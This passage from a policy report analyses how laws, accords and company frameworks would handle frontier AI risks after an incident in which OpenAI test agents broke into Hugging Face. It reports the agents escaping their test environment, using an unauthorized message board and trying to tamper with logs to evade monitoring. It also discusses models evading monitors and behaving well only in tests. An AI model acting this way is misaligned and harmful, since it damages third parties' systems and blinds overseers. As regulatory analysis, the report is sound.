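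That is less certain if OpenAI built the prototype by further training an existing model, because the bill does not specify whether the computing power used to train the original model counts. The threshold also moves with chip rental prices. If they fell by half, a developer could use 80 million chip-hours before the law applied. Cheaper chips and more efficient training could together bring a dangerous model below the threshold.

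The bill covers a company only if it operates such a system and "makes such technology available to a third party" through a hosted service or something similar. OpenAI never offered the prototype to anyone, so the bill does not apply if "such technology" means the particular model that caused the incident. It probably does apply if the phrase means any system above the cost threshold, because OpenAI sells access to other large models.

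**Revenue.** The company must also have earned at least $500 million "from such technology" in the previous calendar year, and the same ambiguity matters even more here. On the narrow reading, an unreleased prototype would fail this test because it has no revenue. The sponsors blame GPT-5.6 Sol for the breach, and OpenAI agrees that several models took part, but GPT-5.6 would also fail because it came out in 2026 and had no revenue in 2025. No model could be covered in the calendar year of its release, and by the following year its developer may have replaced it. On the broad reading, OpenAI passes easily, since its total revenue in 2025 was many times the minimum.

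A court would have good reason to prefer the broad reading, because the narrow one would exempt every new model. But even the broad reading leaves out a new company that has trained a powerful model but not yet sold much. It may also leave out developers that publish their models' weights, since a download is not obviously a hosted service and brings in little direct revenue.

The bill covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately provoking a system to find its faults, and the definition requires a "controlled environment". OpenAI said the breach occurred during an internal evaluation that prompts models to attempt advanced hacking, so its lawyers would have a strong argument that the exclusion applied.

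The government could reply that the agents left the controlled environment when they reached the internet, and that their actions inside Hugging Face's systems were no longer part of a test. This interpretation seems more sensible, because Hugging Face had not agreed to take part. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and a company facing a shutdown order would have strong reason to contest that interpretation.

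If the government won that argument, the breach would still have to match one of four descriptions of a covered incident. It did not kill ten people, and no one has reported that it caused $100 million in damage or that a model interfered with an instruction to shut it down. The agents may have concealed activity from a monitoring system, since Greenblatt reports that they tried to tamper with logs. The best match is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal its developer did not intend. OpenAI described the models' actions as "misaligned" with the goals of their assigned tasks.

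So the Act would have covered the breach only if DHS and the courts took the broad view of both "such technology" and the limits of a test. Even then it would probably have changed little. The Secretary can issue an order only after determining that an incident "has occurred", and this one was over before Hugging Face announced it. OpenAI also disclosed its role well within the 15 days allowed for a report. OpenAI's main failure was not recognizing or acting on the warning signs, and the bill does not require monitoring that would tell a company when to use its off switch.

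The exclusion for testing has a legitimate purpose. Developers give models dangerous tasks to find out what the models will do, and they might run fewer tests if every bad result counted as a loss of control. Congress could keep the exclusion but limit it to tests whose effects stay inside the test environment. It could also cover any system above the cost threshold that a large developer operates, whether or not outsiders can use it.

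If the current wording became law, DHS might be able to extend its rules to internal models without Congress, because the bill directs it to update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year. DHS could not remove the exclusion for testing, because the bill gives it no such power over the definition of a covered incident.

One rough test of a policy is whether it would look much the same after a different incident. The bill does well on this test because it was written before the breach became public. A law written in advance can still fail to cover the next incident. Drafters can reduce that risk by applying their definitions to several detailed scenarios, including at least one involving a model that nobody outside the company has used.

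### Investigations by the states and the Federal Trade Commission

State attorneys general could act under laws they already had. In late September California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into the incidents, ITWeb reports. Bonta said developers have a moral and legal duty to keep their models, whether in testing or already in use, from carrying out or assisting cyber attacks. He also joined more than 20 other state attorneys general in asking Congress to regulate large AI models urgently.

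A subpoena can force a company to hand over documents, which nobody could do under the White House's voluntary arrangements. But to win a penalty, an attorney general has to prove that the company broke an existing law. Computer crime laws usually apply to people who knowingly enter a system without permission, and no OpenAI employee is known to have chosen Hugging Face as a target. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

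A private lawsuit may provide an early answer on whether developers are liable for what their agents do. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that a class action in San Francisco accuses OpenAI of violating California's computer fraud law, and that the plaintiffs argue the agents' autonomy is no defence. Anthropic warned investors in September that it too might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Uncertainty about liability may make developers more careful, but it gives them little guidance on which precautions would be enough.

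An official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the breach. Because the FTC polices unfair and deceptive business practices in general, it can investigate several companies without waiting for each to have an incident. It can also treat a company's broken public promise as deception, which could become important for the White House accord.

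### The British and Australian responses

Australia opened an inquiry into the Medicare case. The long delay is an obvious subject for the inquiry, because a government cannot contain an intrusion that nobody has noticed or reported.

In Britain, AI minister Kanishka Narayan announced a plan on 12 October, much of which concerned cyber defence. Government teams had already used frontier AI to find and fix more than 1,000 weaknesses in official systems, and ministers would now extend that work. Narayan said a central monitoring service had helped cut the time needed to repair a known weakness from 50 days to eight. Faster repairs protect against any attacker, so this part of the plan would be useful even if no AI agent escaped from a test again.

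Narayan also asked the National Cyber Security Centre and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, to help develop ways of containing incidents caused by AI agents. UK AISI had just resumed testing American models before release, beginning with models such as Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Trump administration had previously blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing them, Infosecurity Magazine reports. The US government can therefore cut off UK AISI's access to American models, and Narayan's plan does not change that.

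The legal part of the plan was an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before the House of Lords. Ministers would look at how organizations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. Using an existing bill could save a year or more. But it also ties the new measures to a law about essential services, and that law may not cover the companies that build frontier AI.

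Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, said in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plan contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She said incident reporting was still only under consideration and might apply only to victims. If so, a hospital would have to report that an agent had broken in, but the developer that had lost control of the agent would not have to report it.

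The government would say it was still working out the details, and Narayan did promise to "legislate wherever necessary". Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks welcomed the emphasis on detecting threats and warned against heavy regulation that would make Britain less competitive. Both points are reasonable about a plan that was one day old, but they would be weaker if the bill passed without any duty on developers, since Parliament might not return to the subject for years.

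Narayan told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. OpenAI had no plan to release the model that attacked Hugging Face, so the attack could have happened even if the company had followed this advice.

### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, 70 days after OpenAI's disclosure. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes a two-page document with four layers of control:

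- Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment, meaning whether they behave as intended.
- An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

On 3 December officials and the companies agreed on dates. By 31 December each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for its controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards, and it "will aim" to have the board committee review its compliance, according to CNA.

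An auditor could start work in December, a month before the standards for the controls are due. The auditor may help write them, but then it would be checking its own work.

The accord covers a broader range of risks than Trump's order of 2 June, including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The companies also promise that their models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The incidents clearly influenced that promise, and the December milestones also call for controls that stop models from entering systems unexpectedly. The accord does not mention theft of model weights, so a company could complete all four layers on time and still have weak defences against a spy service.

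The accord applies "during training and deployment", so a company cannot wait until it has customers to put the controls in place. It does not define deployment or explicitly mention internal tests. But a promise that models will not hack other people's systems makes little sense if it exempts models under test, and in this respect the accord addresses the Hugging Face breach more directly than the Kill Switch Act does.

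The companies have dates for setting up their controls, but no capability threshold at which they must add safeguards or stop training. They must fix any problem that the auditors find, but there is no deadline and no rule about whether the model may keep running in the meantime. An auditor who discovered that a model could escape from its test environment would report this to the board committee, which would have almost complete discretion over how to respond.

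Nobody outside the company can compel it to do more. The accord has no penalties, and Duball found no enforcement mechanism, although Trump called the accord "morally binding". The company also chooses the auditor and presumably pays it, which gives the auditor some reason to be lenient. Under the accord, the auditor reports to the company's board, and no clause requires it to tell the government or the public what it finds.

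The process for revising the accord is also loose. The signatories promise to meet regularly and develop standards, and they accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*), but they set no date for deciding whether to do so. A future president could ignore the accord without repealing anything.

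The accord's defenders can make a good case. Congress had not passed a general law on frontier AI, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had already made the principles in an earlier congressional report obsolete. A statute written in September might also have become obsolete. The accord secured commitments from most of the leading American developers at the same time, and they can change their controls as soon as engineers learn something new. Trump also argued that the models are too complex for outsiders to examine easily. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord a start and did not claim that it would be enough by itself.

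Voluntary controls can also prepare the way for binding ones. Reactor owners set up their own inspection institute within months of the Three Mile Island accident, and it did useful work. If the AI auditors develop sound methods, legislators could later require every developer to use them. Plaintiffs might cite the accord in court as evidence of what a careful developer does, and the FTC could take action against a company that falsely claimed to comply.

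However, the nuclear comparison is only partly favourable. Reactor owners let their competitors inspect their plants while a regulator that could close those plants oversaw them. The AI companies face no equivalent regulator, and when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors, he left out the FTC. Alex Pascal, who directs a research centre on technology at Harvard, argued that only strong liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the danger.

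The claim of speed also needs qualification. The accord took 70 days to sign, and another 65 days passed before anyone set dates. The first controls were due 163 days after OpenAI's disclosure. A company may have acted sooner on its own, but the accord did not require it to.

According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the White House's SI Force, a task force on AI chaired by the Director of National Intelligence, also told developers in October to report incidents. Gold traces the task force's first action to the visa applications submitted by Anthropic's test model. Officials were still reacting to the latest incident, even after the companies had promised general controls.

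### The responses compared

The delays in the table run from 21 July, when the public learned that OpenAI's models were responsible. Counting from Hugging Face's announcement would add five days to each. The Kill Switch Act has by far the shortest delay, but only because introducing a bill takes much less time than passing one. By early December it had imposed no duties.

| Response | Delay in days | Legal force by 4 December | Risks covered | Does it reach internal tests? |
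|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, introduced 23 July | 2 | None; would be binding if passed | Loss of control, resistance to shutdown and severe unintended harm | Doubtful |
| California subpoena, late September | About 65 | Binding demand for information | Cyber attacks that developers cause or enable | Yes, in the attorney general's view |
| White House accord, 29 September | 70 | None | Cyber, biological and chemical threats; models entering systems unexpectedly | Probably |
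| FTC investigation, confirmed 30 September | Began before the disclosure | Existing powers over unfair and deceptive practices | Not public | Not public |
| British plan, 12 October | 83 | None; amendments under consideration | Cyber attacks and loss of control, mainly in essential services | Not settled |
| Accord deadlines, set 3 December | 135 | None | Mainly models entering systems unexpectedly | Probably |

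## Listing the risks and checking what existing laws cover

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the European Union and California already had laws in force on the most capable models, and New York and Illinois had adopted theirs. Legislators meant all four laws to cover several risks. Checking whether they do requires a list of the risks, and a comprehensive framework has to start from the same list.

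### Three ways to draw up the list

IAPS's *Adapting Cybersecurity Frameworks to Manage Frontier AI Risks* compares three methods that security specialists already use.

Listing by function starts from the jobs that any organization has to do to manage risk. The Cybersecurity Framework of NIST, the US standards agency, names six: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. This method is good for finding jobs that nobody is doing. For example, OpenAI's neglect of the warning signs before the Hugging Face breach was a failure to detect and respond. But the method doesn't specify which threats the organization faces. A developer could have a sensible entry for all six functions and still be defenceless against a spy service, because its staff planned only for ordinary criminals.

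Risks can be listed by stage, by considering what could go wrong at each point from a model's training to its use by the public. This quickly exposes rules that start too late, such as those that take effect only on release. It is less effective at finding dangers outside the developer's own work, such as chip smuggling, which a study of how an American company builds its models would not reveal.

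Listing by threat means recording the techniques that attackers use. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, maintains one such database for computer systems in general (ATT&CK) and another for AI systems (ATLAS). The entries are specific enough for engineers to test their defences against each one. However, these databases depend heavily on attacks that people have already seen or tried. They are also designed around malicious attackers, so an AI agent that exceeds its authorization while trying to finish its task doesn't fit well.

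IAPS recommends that developers and policymakers start with functions, because NIST has already published guidance, and develop the other two for later use. This is sensible for a company that needs a working programme soon. Combining threats with stages is more useful for checking a law, because it shows where a duty is missing. A reviewer can then use the functions to ask questions about each entry, such as who would notice the event and who would respond.

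Drafters can compile the list from past incidents and near misses, test results, and what specialists expect in the next few years. They should write each entry as an event, such as "an employee copies the weights", because it is much easier to tell whether a law covers an event than whether it covers a category such as "insider risk". If an event fits none of the entries, the list may need a new one.

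The table gives examples for the main AI security risks.

| Risk | Training | Internal deployment | Release | After release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft and sabotage | Someone plants corrupt training data | An insider copies the weights | More suppliers get access to the model | A thief runs a copy that nobody can recall |
| Cyber misuse | Hacking skill emerges unnoticed | An employee misuses a version without safeguards | Criminals become customers | Users find ways around the safeguards |
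| Chemical and biological misuse | Dangerous biological skill emerges unnoticed | An employee gets help that customers could not | Untrained people get expert help | Users strip safeguards from published weights |
| Unauthorized agent action | An agent breaks out of a test | An agent misuses staff permissions | Customers connect agents to their own systems | Many copies fail in the same way |
| Loss of control in internal use | A model learns to behave well only in tests | A model evades monitoring | The developer releases a model with the same fault | Later models inherit the fault |
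| Automated AI research | Models design their successors' training | People check a shrinking share of the work | Other companies use the model for research | New models arrive before anyone understands the last one |
| Diversion of chips | A barred company trains a model | A barred company runs its models privately | It sells access to them | It keeps renting chips through a front company |

Some events belong in two rows. If an agent copies its own weights to an outside server, that is both theft and an unauthorized action, and it could lead to loss of control.

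### What the laws require

The laws adopted so far either put duties on developers (the EU and three US states) or deal with the people who check developers' work (two further California laws).

| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Start | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, or that the EU designates | Evaluate models, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, maintain cybersecurity | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
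| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, report incidents and internal risks to the state | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, plus a filing on ownership | January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
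| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 | As in New York |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | AI auditors | Meet state criteria for official designation (SB 813); register (AB 1405) | Signed September 2026; designation criteria due by January 2028 | None for a developer that goes without an audit |

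The EU's four duties are broadly worded. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, European legislators left the detail to a Code of Practice because the technology was so new. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that sign must have outside experts evaluate a model unless it is similar to one already considered safe enough or the company cannot find suitable evaluators. Industry objected that even this requirement went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the working group on technical safeguards, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework".

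The three state laws share most of their wording. SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" on how it approaches ten subjects, including the capability thresholds it uses, the safeguards it applies, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of using its models internally. The developer chooses what to promise in the framework, and the attorney general can seek a fine if it breaks those promises.

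This arrangement makes voluntary commitments enforceable without requiring legislators to understand the engineering, but it also gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the commitments vague. New York's law may help a little, because the amended text from the New York State Senate (2026) requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California requires a description of how the developer "approaches" them. New York's law also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that can issue regulations and request more information. However, CSIS criticizes New York for removing whistleblower protections, which California and Illinois both have.

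Illinois was the first state to require audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The bill passed the state House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, a day before OpenAI's agents began using their unauthorized message board. Under the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the audit's result. The developer must publish the auditor's report with sensitive material removed.

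But the auditor checks mainly whether the developer has complied with the law, so a developer could pass by faithfully following a weak framework. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, which gives a good auditor some room to point out a weakness that breaks no rule.

California's SB 813 may eventually produce better auditors. It directs a state agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", private bodies that the state recognizes as competent to assess AI risks. Developers don't have to hire one, but a company worried about lawsuits might pay for an audit. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that follows a recognized standard is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if someone later sues the developer for harm. CIO Dive reports that the companion law, AB 1405, sets up a state registry of AI auditors with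 standards for their independence and integrity.

For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Several violations could add up, and a lawsuit by the attorney general would be bad publicity, but the state fines alone are unlikely to change a decision about a major product. California requires smaller companies that train models above the computing threshold to report serious incidents and publish basic information about new models, but its main fines apply only to developers above the revenue threshold.

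### How definitions narrow the laws

Most of the state duties depend on the term "catastrophic risk". In all three laws, it means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute substantially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in "a single incident". The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
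- carry out a cyber attack or a serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Suppose an unsupervised agent attacks 30 hospital groups over a year and does $40 million of damage to each. The total is $1.2 billion, but no single attack comes near the threshold. The state might argue that the campaign was one incident, and the developer would surely argue that it was 30. An earlier version of SB 53 would have avoided the dispute with the wording "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", as quoted in MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

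Even the earlier wording would not cover attackers who acted independently. If ten strangers each used a model to make a poison and each injured 20 people, 200 people would be hurt without any incident reaching 50. Most of the danger from a widely used model may come from such cases. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a bipartisan draft of a federal law leaves out the requirement that the harm come from a single incident.

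A reasonable argument for the restriction is that, without it, a developer might have to add up every crime in which its model played some part. Legislators could keep the restriction for incidents but drop it for risk assessments, so that a developer would at least have to consider whether many moderate harms could come from one model.

The condition about human oversight has a larger effect. If a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service directs a model through an attack on a power grid, people are supervising the model, so on a plain reading the attack is not a catastrophic risk under any of the three laws. That excludes much of the cyber misuse seen so far. Many developers cover such misuse in their frameworks, though these laws don't require it.

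SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased model weights, which is more than the federal responses to the warnings of 2025 and 2026 required. But a developer must report a theft of weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. A spy who copies the weights injures nobody at the time, so the state may not learn of the theft until much later, if at all. The law's whistleblower protections use a broader definition, which also includes thefts that damage or destroy property.

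The Hugging Face breach is a useful test of SB 53's coverage because the law was already in force. As far as anyone knows, the breach fell far short of the law's thresholds for casualties and damage. It might still count as a critical safety incident because OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs, and the term also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. SB 53 makes an exception for tests "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI was testing for hacking, so the exception may not apply to deception. The AI Kill Switch Act has a broader exception, which excludes structured testing in general.

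SB 53 also requires large developers to publish their approach to models that circumvent oversight during internal use. California's attorney general can therefore ask whether OpenAI followed its own framework. OpenAI could reply that a test is not "internal use", which SB 53 does not define.

### What the laws leave uncovered

Comparing the laws with the table of risks and stages gives the following result.

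| Risk | EU Act and Code | The three state laws | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft and sabotage | Cybersecurity duty | Security plan for unreleased weights | Thefts that injure nobody; corrupt training data |
| Cyber misuse | Risk assessment and safeguards | Only attacks without human oversight | Attacks that people direct, at every stage |
| Chemical and biological misuse | Risk assessment and safeguards | Assessment before release or extensive internal use | No fixed check during training |
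| Unauthorized agent action | Partly, as cyber attack or loss of control | Only if one incident could be catastrophic | Break-ins of moderate size |
| Loss of control in internal use | Uncertain if the model never reaches the market | Published plan and regular summaries to the state | Models in training or under test |
| Automated AI research | Not a separate risk | Not named | Internal deployment |
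| Diversion of chips | None | None | Every stage |

Existing laws cover chemical and biological misuse better than any other risk on the list, but the state laws require developers to review a model only when deciding to release it or use it extensively inside the company. A model could acquire a dangerous skill early in a training run that lasts months, and nobody would be required to check for it until the run ended.

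The state laws cover internal deployment better than most other policies. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. EU duties mainly concern models placed on the European market, so a purely internal model may fall outside them. However, signatories of the Code also agree to assess risks during development.

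None of the laws treats automated AI research as a separate risk. A developer might discuss it under internal use, but could also conclude that faster research is unlikely by itself to kill 50 people in a single incident. The developer could be right about that and still overlook the problem, which is that people gradually lose the ability to check the work.

The state laws omit chip diversion because the US Commerce Department, not the states, has authority over exports. Omitting a risk is acceptable if another law covers it, but someone has to confirm that it does. For model weights, Commerce has dropped its export control, and the state laws only require developers to publish and follow plans they choose themselves.

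The EU regime covers more. CSIS points out that it also includes violations of fundamental rights, large-scale manipulation and harm to the environment. Much of this is outside AI security, and a developer that spends time on a long list of social harms may have less time to prevent theft of its model weights. But the EU's broader coverage of cyber attacks and its lower computing threshold are clear advantages for security.

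### How a list goes wrong

When a law lists the subjects a company must address, the company can write a section on each and an auditor can confirm that the sections exist, without either judging how well the risks are handled. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, found that publishing a safety framework had become common practice among leading AI companies. Yet only three of the seven it assessed reported substantial testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. CSIS cites this finding as a sign that the most widely accepted measures may not be enough.

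Officials could check whether assessments change what developers do by asking each developer once a year which releases it had delayed, which safeguards it had added and which tests it had dropped as useless because of its framework. A careful company might honestly have nothing to report one year, but if no company ever reported a change, the frameworks would probably be just paperwork.

A risk can also be on the list without any agency being responsible for dealing with it. California's Office of Emergency Services receives developers' summaries of internal risks, but SB 53 gives the office no power to make a developer change what it is doing. The attorney general can sue a developer for breaking a commitment in its framework, but that doesn't help if the developer made no commitment about the danger. Such a gap is easy to overlook because the reports keep arriving. An exercise would reveal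 it if officials received a fictional report that a model is evading its monitors and had to decide who calls the company and what they can demand. The exercise might show, for instance, that two agencies each expect the other to call.

Thresholds become outdated in a more measurable way. As of May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much computation developers use, listed only three models above the states' threshold of 10²⁶ operations and about 15 between that and the EU's 10²⁵. Developers disclose little about training, so the true number above the higher threshold is probably larger. The three models included GPT-4.5 but none from Anthropic, which had announced Mythos a month earlier. This shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell which models a law covers.

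A fixed compute threshold also covers fewer dangerous models as training becomes more efficient. Suppose the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ in one year, 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three. A model with the same dangerous skills would then fall below the state laws' threshold after one year and below the EU's after three.

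Distillation can have the same effect much sooner, because the imitator does not repeat the original training. The state laws count any computation that a developer spends on modifying an existing model, which the AI Kill Switch Act leaves unclear, but not the computation behind a separate model whose answers the developer copied. CSIS reports that an earlier version of New York's law covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in computing, but legislators dropped that provision.

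Officials could detect this failure by giving the same dangerous-capability tests to some models below the threshold. If those models score as well as regulated ones, the threshold is in the wrong place. The EU can then designate a smaller model directly. Officials in California, New York and Illinois can only recommend new definitions to their legislatures, starting in 2027, 2028 and 2029 respectively. The states' approach gives elected representatives control over who has to comply, but several generations of models could be released before a definition changes.

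### Whether one list can fit such different risks

The risks in the table have little in common. Protecting people from an engineered virus takes biologists and vaccine factories, while catching a chip smuggler takes customs officers and shipping records. Specialists can estimate the damage from a cyber attack fairly well, but they do not agree on a definition of loss of control. Critics can reasonably say that putting all these risks on one list encourages legislators to invent a common measure for them, and the state laws support this criticism. Fifty casualties may be a sensible threshold for a chemical attack, but a government that applies it to the theft of model weights will not ask about a theft until people have been killed or injured.

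The best argument for addressing these risks together is that several of them, though different, call for the same safeguards. Strict limits on which people and programs can access the model weights hinder spies, employees who want a version without restrictions, and agents that try to copy themselves. Good activity logs help a developer catch criminal customers and reconstruct what an agent did. A properly isolated test environment protects outsiders both from a model that is skilled at hacking and from one that ignores instructions. If each risk had a separate law, developers might have to build and document the same safeguards several times, or each legislature might assume that some other law already required them.

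This reply works better for some risks than others. Chip diversion has almost nothing in common with the other risks except the people who might benefit from it, and more logging would not speed up a vaccine. So a government can keep one list to look for gaps and overlaps while setting a separate threshold and naming a separate agency for each risk. The threshold could be any unauthorized copy of the weights for theft and a test result for biological misuse.

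A failure in a shared safeguard also weakens protection against every risk it covers. For example, if an agent can alter the activity logs, the developer loses evidence about theft, customer misuse and the agent's own behaviour. IAPS therefore recommends "defense-in-depth", or several layers of protection, so that one failure is not enough to cause harm. In this case, a developer could keep a second copy of the logs on a system that none of its models can reach.

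## Testing models and fixing the response in advance

Once officials have a list of risks, they need a way to tell which models pose them and a plan for those that do. Leading developers began publishing such plans for their own models in 2023. In each plan, the developer defines a dangerous capability, measures it, sets a threshold, and decides in advance what to do if a model reaches it.

### From a dangerous capability to a preset response

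With biological weapons, for example, a developer first describes how harm could come about, such as someone with basic scientific training making a known pathogen with a model's help. It then defines the ability the model would need. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the policies of 12 companies, includes OpenAI's definition. The model must give such a person "meaningful" help compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed date is sensible because if developers compared each model only with the previous year's, every model might seem to add little while the total help grew large.

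Next, testers measure the ability. They usually begin with question sets, which are cheap, then move on to slower expert reviews and uplift studies. They have to try hard to bring out what a model can do, because careless testing makes it look weaker than it is. Anthropic (2026) lists several lapses from its first year of testing under such a policy, including tests that left out basic techniques such as taking the best of several attempts.

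A developer can state the threshold as a score or in words. xAI and a smaller developer, Magic, rely heavily on scores, while Microsoft prefers words because they are more flexible. Outsiders can check a score more easily, but it stops being useful once most models exceed it. A verbal description stays useful for longer, but someone has to interpret terms such as "meaningful". The threshold also needs a safety margin because models can improve between tests. Anthropic's early policy called for a margin covering a sixfold increase in scale, but the company later acknowledged that its methods could not confidently predict that far ahead.

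Finally, the developer decides in advance how to respond when a model reaches a given risk level. OpenAI has two levels for each risk. A model that reaches "High" needs security controls during development and safeguards against severe harm before release. One that reaches "Critical" needs those safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. In December 2025, nine of the 12 companies had capability thresholds, and eight, including Anthropic, stated conditions under which they would halt development.

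Testing models and fixing the response in advance is a third option besides waiting for harm and regulating every model at once. A government that waits may discover a dangerous ability only after people have been harmed, while one that regulates every model imposes the same requirements on harmless models as on dangerous ones. If test results trigger the strict rules, those rules apply only to models that have shown a dangerous ability, and they apply before anyone has used it. Until then, the main burden is testing. Someone who thinks models are decades away from dangerous biological abilities can therefore support the same rule as someone who expects them next year.

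Deciding early also makes it harder to back down. In late 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission put aside a draft order to close the Davis-Besse plant after the owner asked for more time. Granting that request would have been harder if a published rule had already specified what evidence required a shutdown.

### OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published its thresholds in December 2023 in a policy called the Preparedness Framework. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the framework's Critical level for hacking. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

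On 6 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule this out, and it announced the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Nobody had yet shown that Astra was that capable, but the company treated the doubt as reason enough to act. It tightened its security controls, including isolated test environments, restricted network access and better protection for the weights. It also paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

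Staff then looked for better evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can write attacks that use known flaws. It might have seen some of the answers in training, so staff built a new version from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and it found and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary account. OpenAI designated the model Critical on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026).

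OpenAI released Astra two days later, 27 days after the first announcement, but initially let only a small group of testers use the model's most advanced hacking skills. The company said the version with safeguards refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests designed to trick it into helping, compared with 59% for Sol.

OpenAI had also slowed its training. It stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the slowdown to both the Hugging Face breach and the early evidence about Astra, so the threshold only partly explains it. The breach came first, and OpenAI paused some research immediately afterwards.

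One of the new rules sets a response in advance. If OpenAI's monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity instead of discussing it for longer. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

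OpenAI's framework led the company to publish an alarming result about its own product, delay valuable work and restrict what customers could do. But OpenAI also wrote the threshold, ran the main tests and decided that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The company has to interpret that phrase, so two careful people could look at the same evidence and disagree about whether Astra was ready.

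The Critical level would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI had rated Sol, one of the models involved, only High. Besides Sol's skill, the danger came from its tendency to attack and OpenAI's failure to isolate it, and a threshold based only on skill covers neither. OpenAI promised in August to revise the framework, and by November its *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate protections for research, internal use and release, including alignment tests for models in internal use.

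### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

One of the three reasons Anthropic (2026) gave was that its tests did not give clear answers. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are available before such trials finish.

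Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as models reached the thresholds, but US politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic also could not meet the strictest requirements alone. RAND, a research organization, says the level of security needed to stop the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would likely require help from national security agencies.

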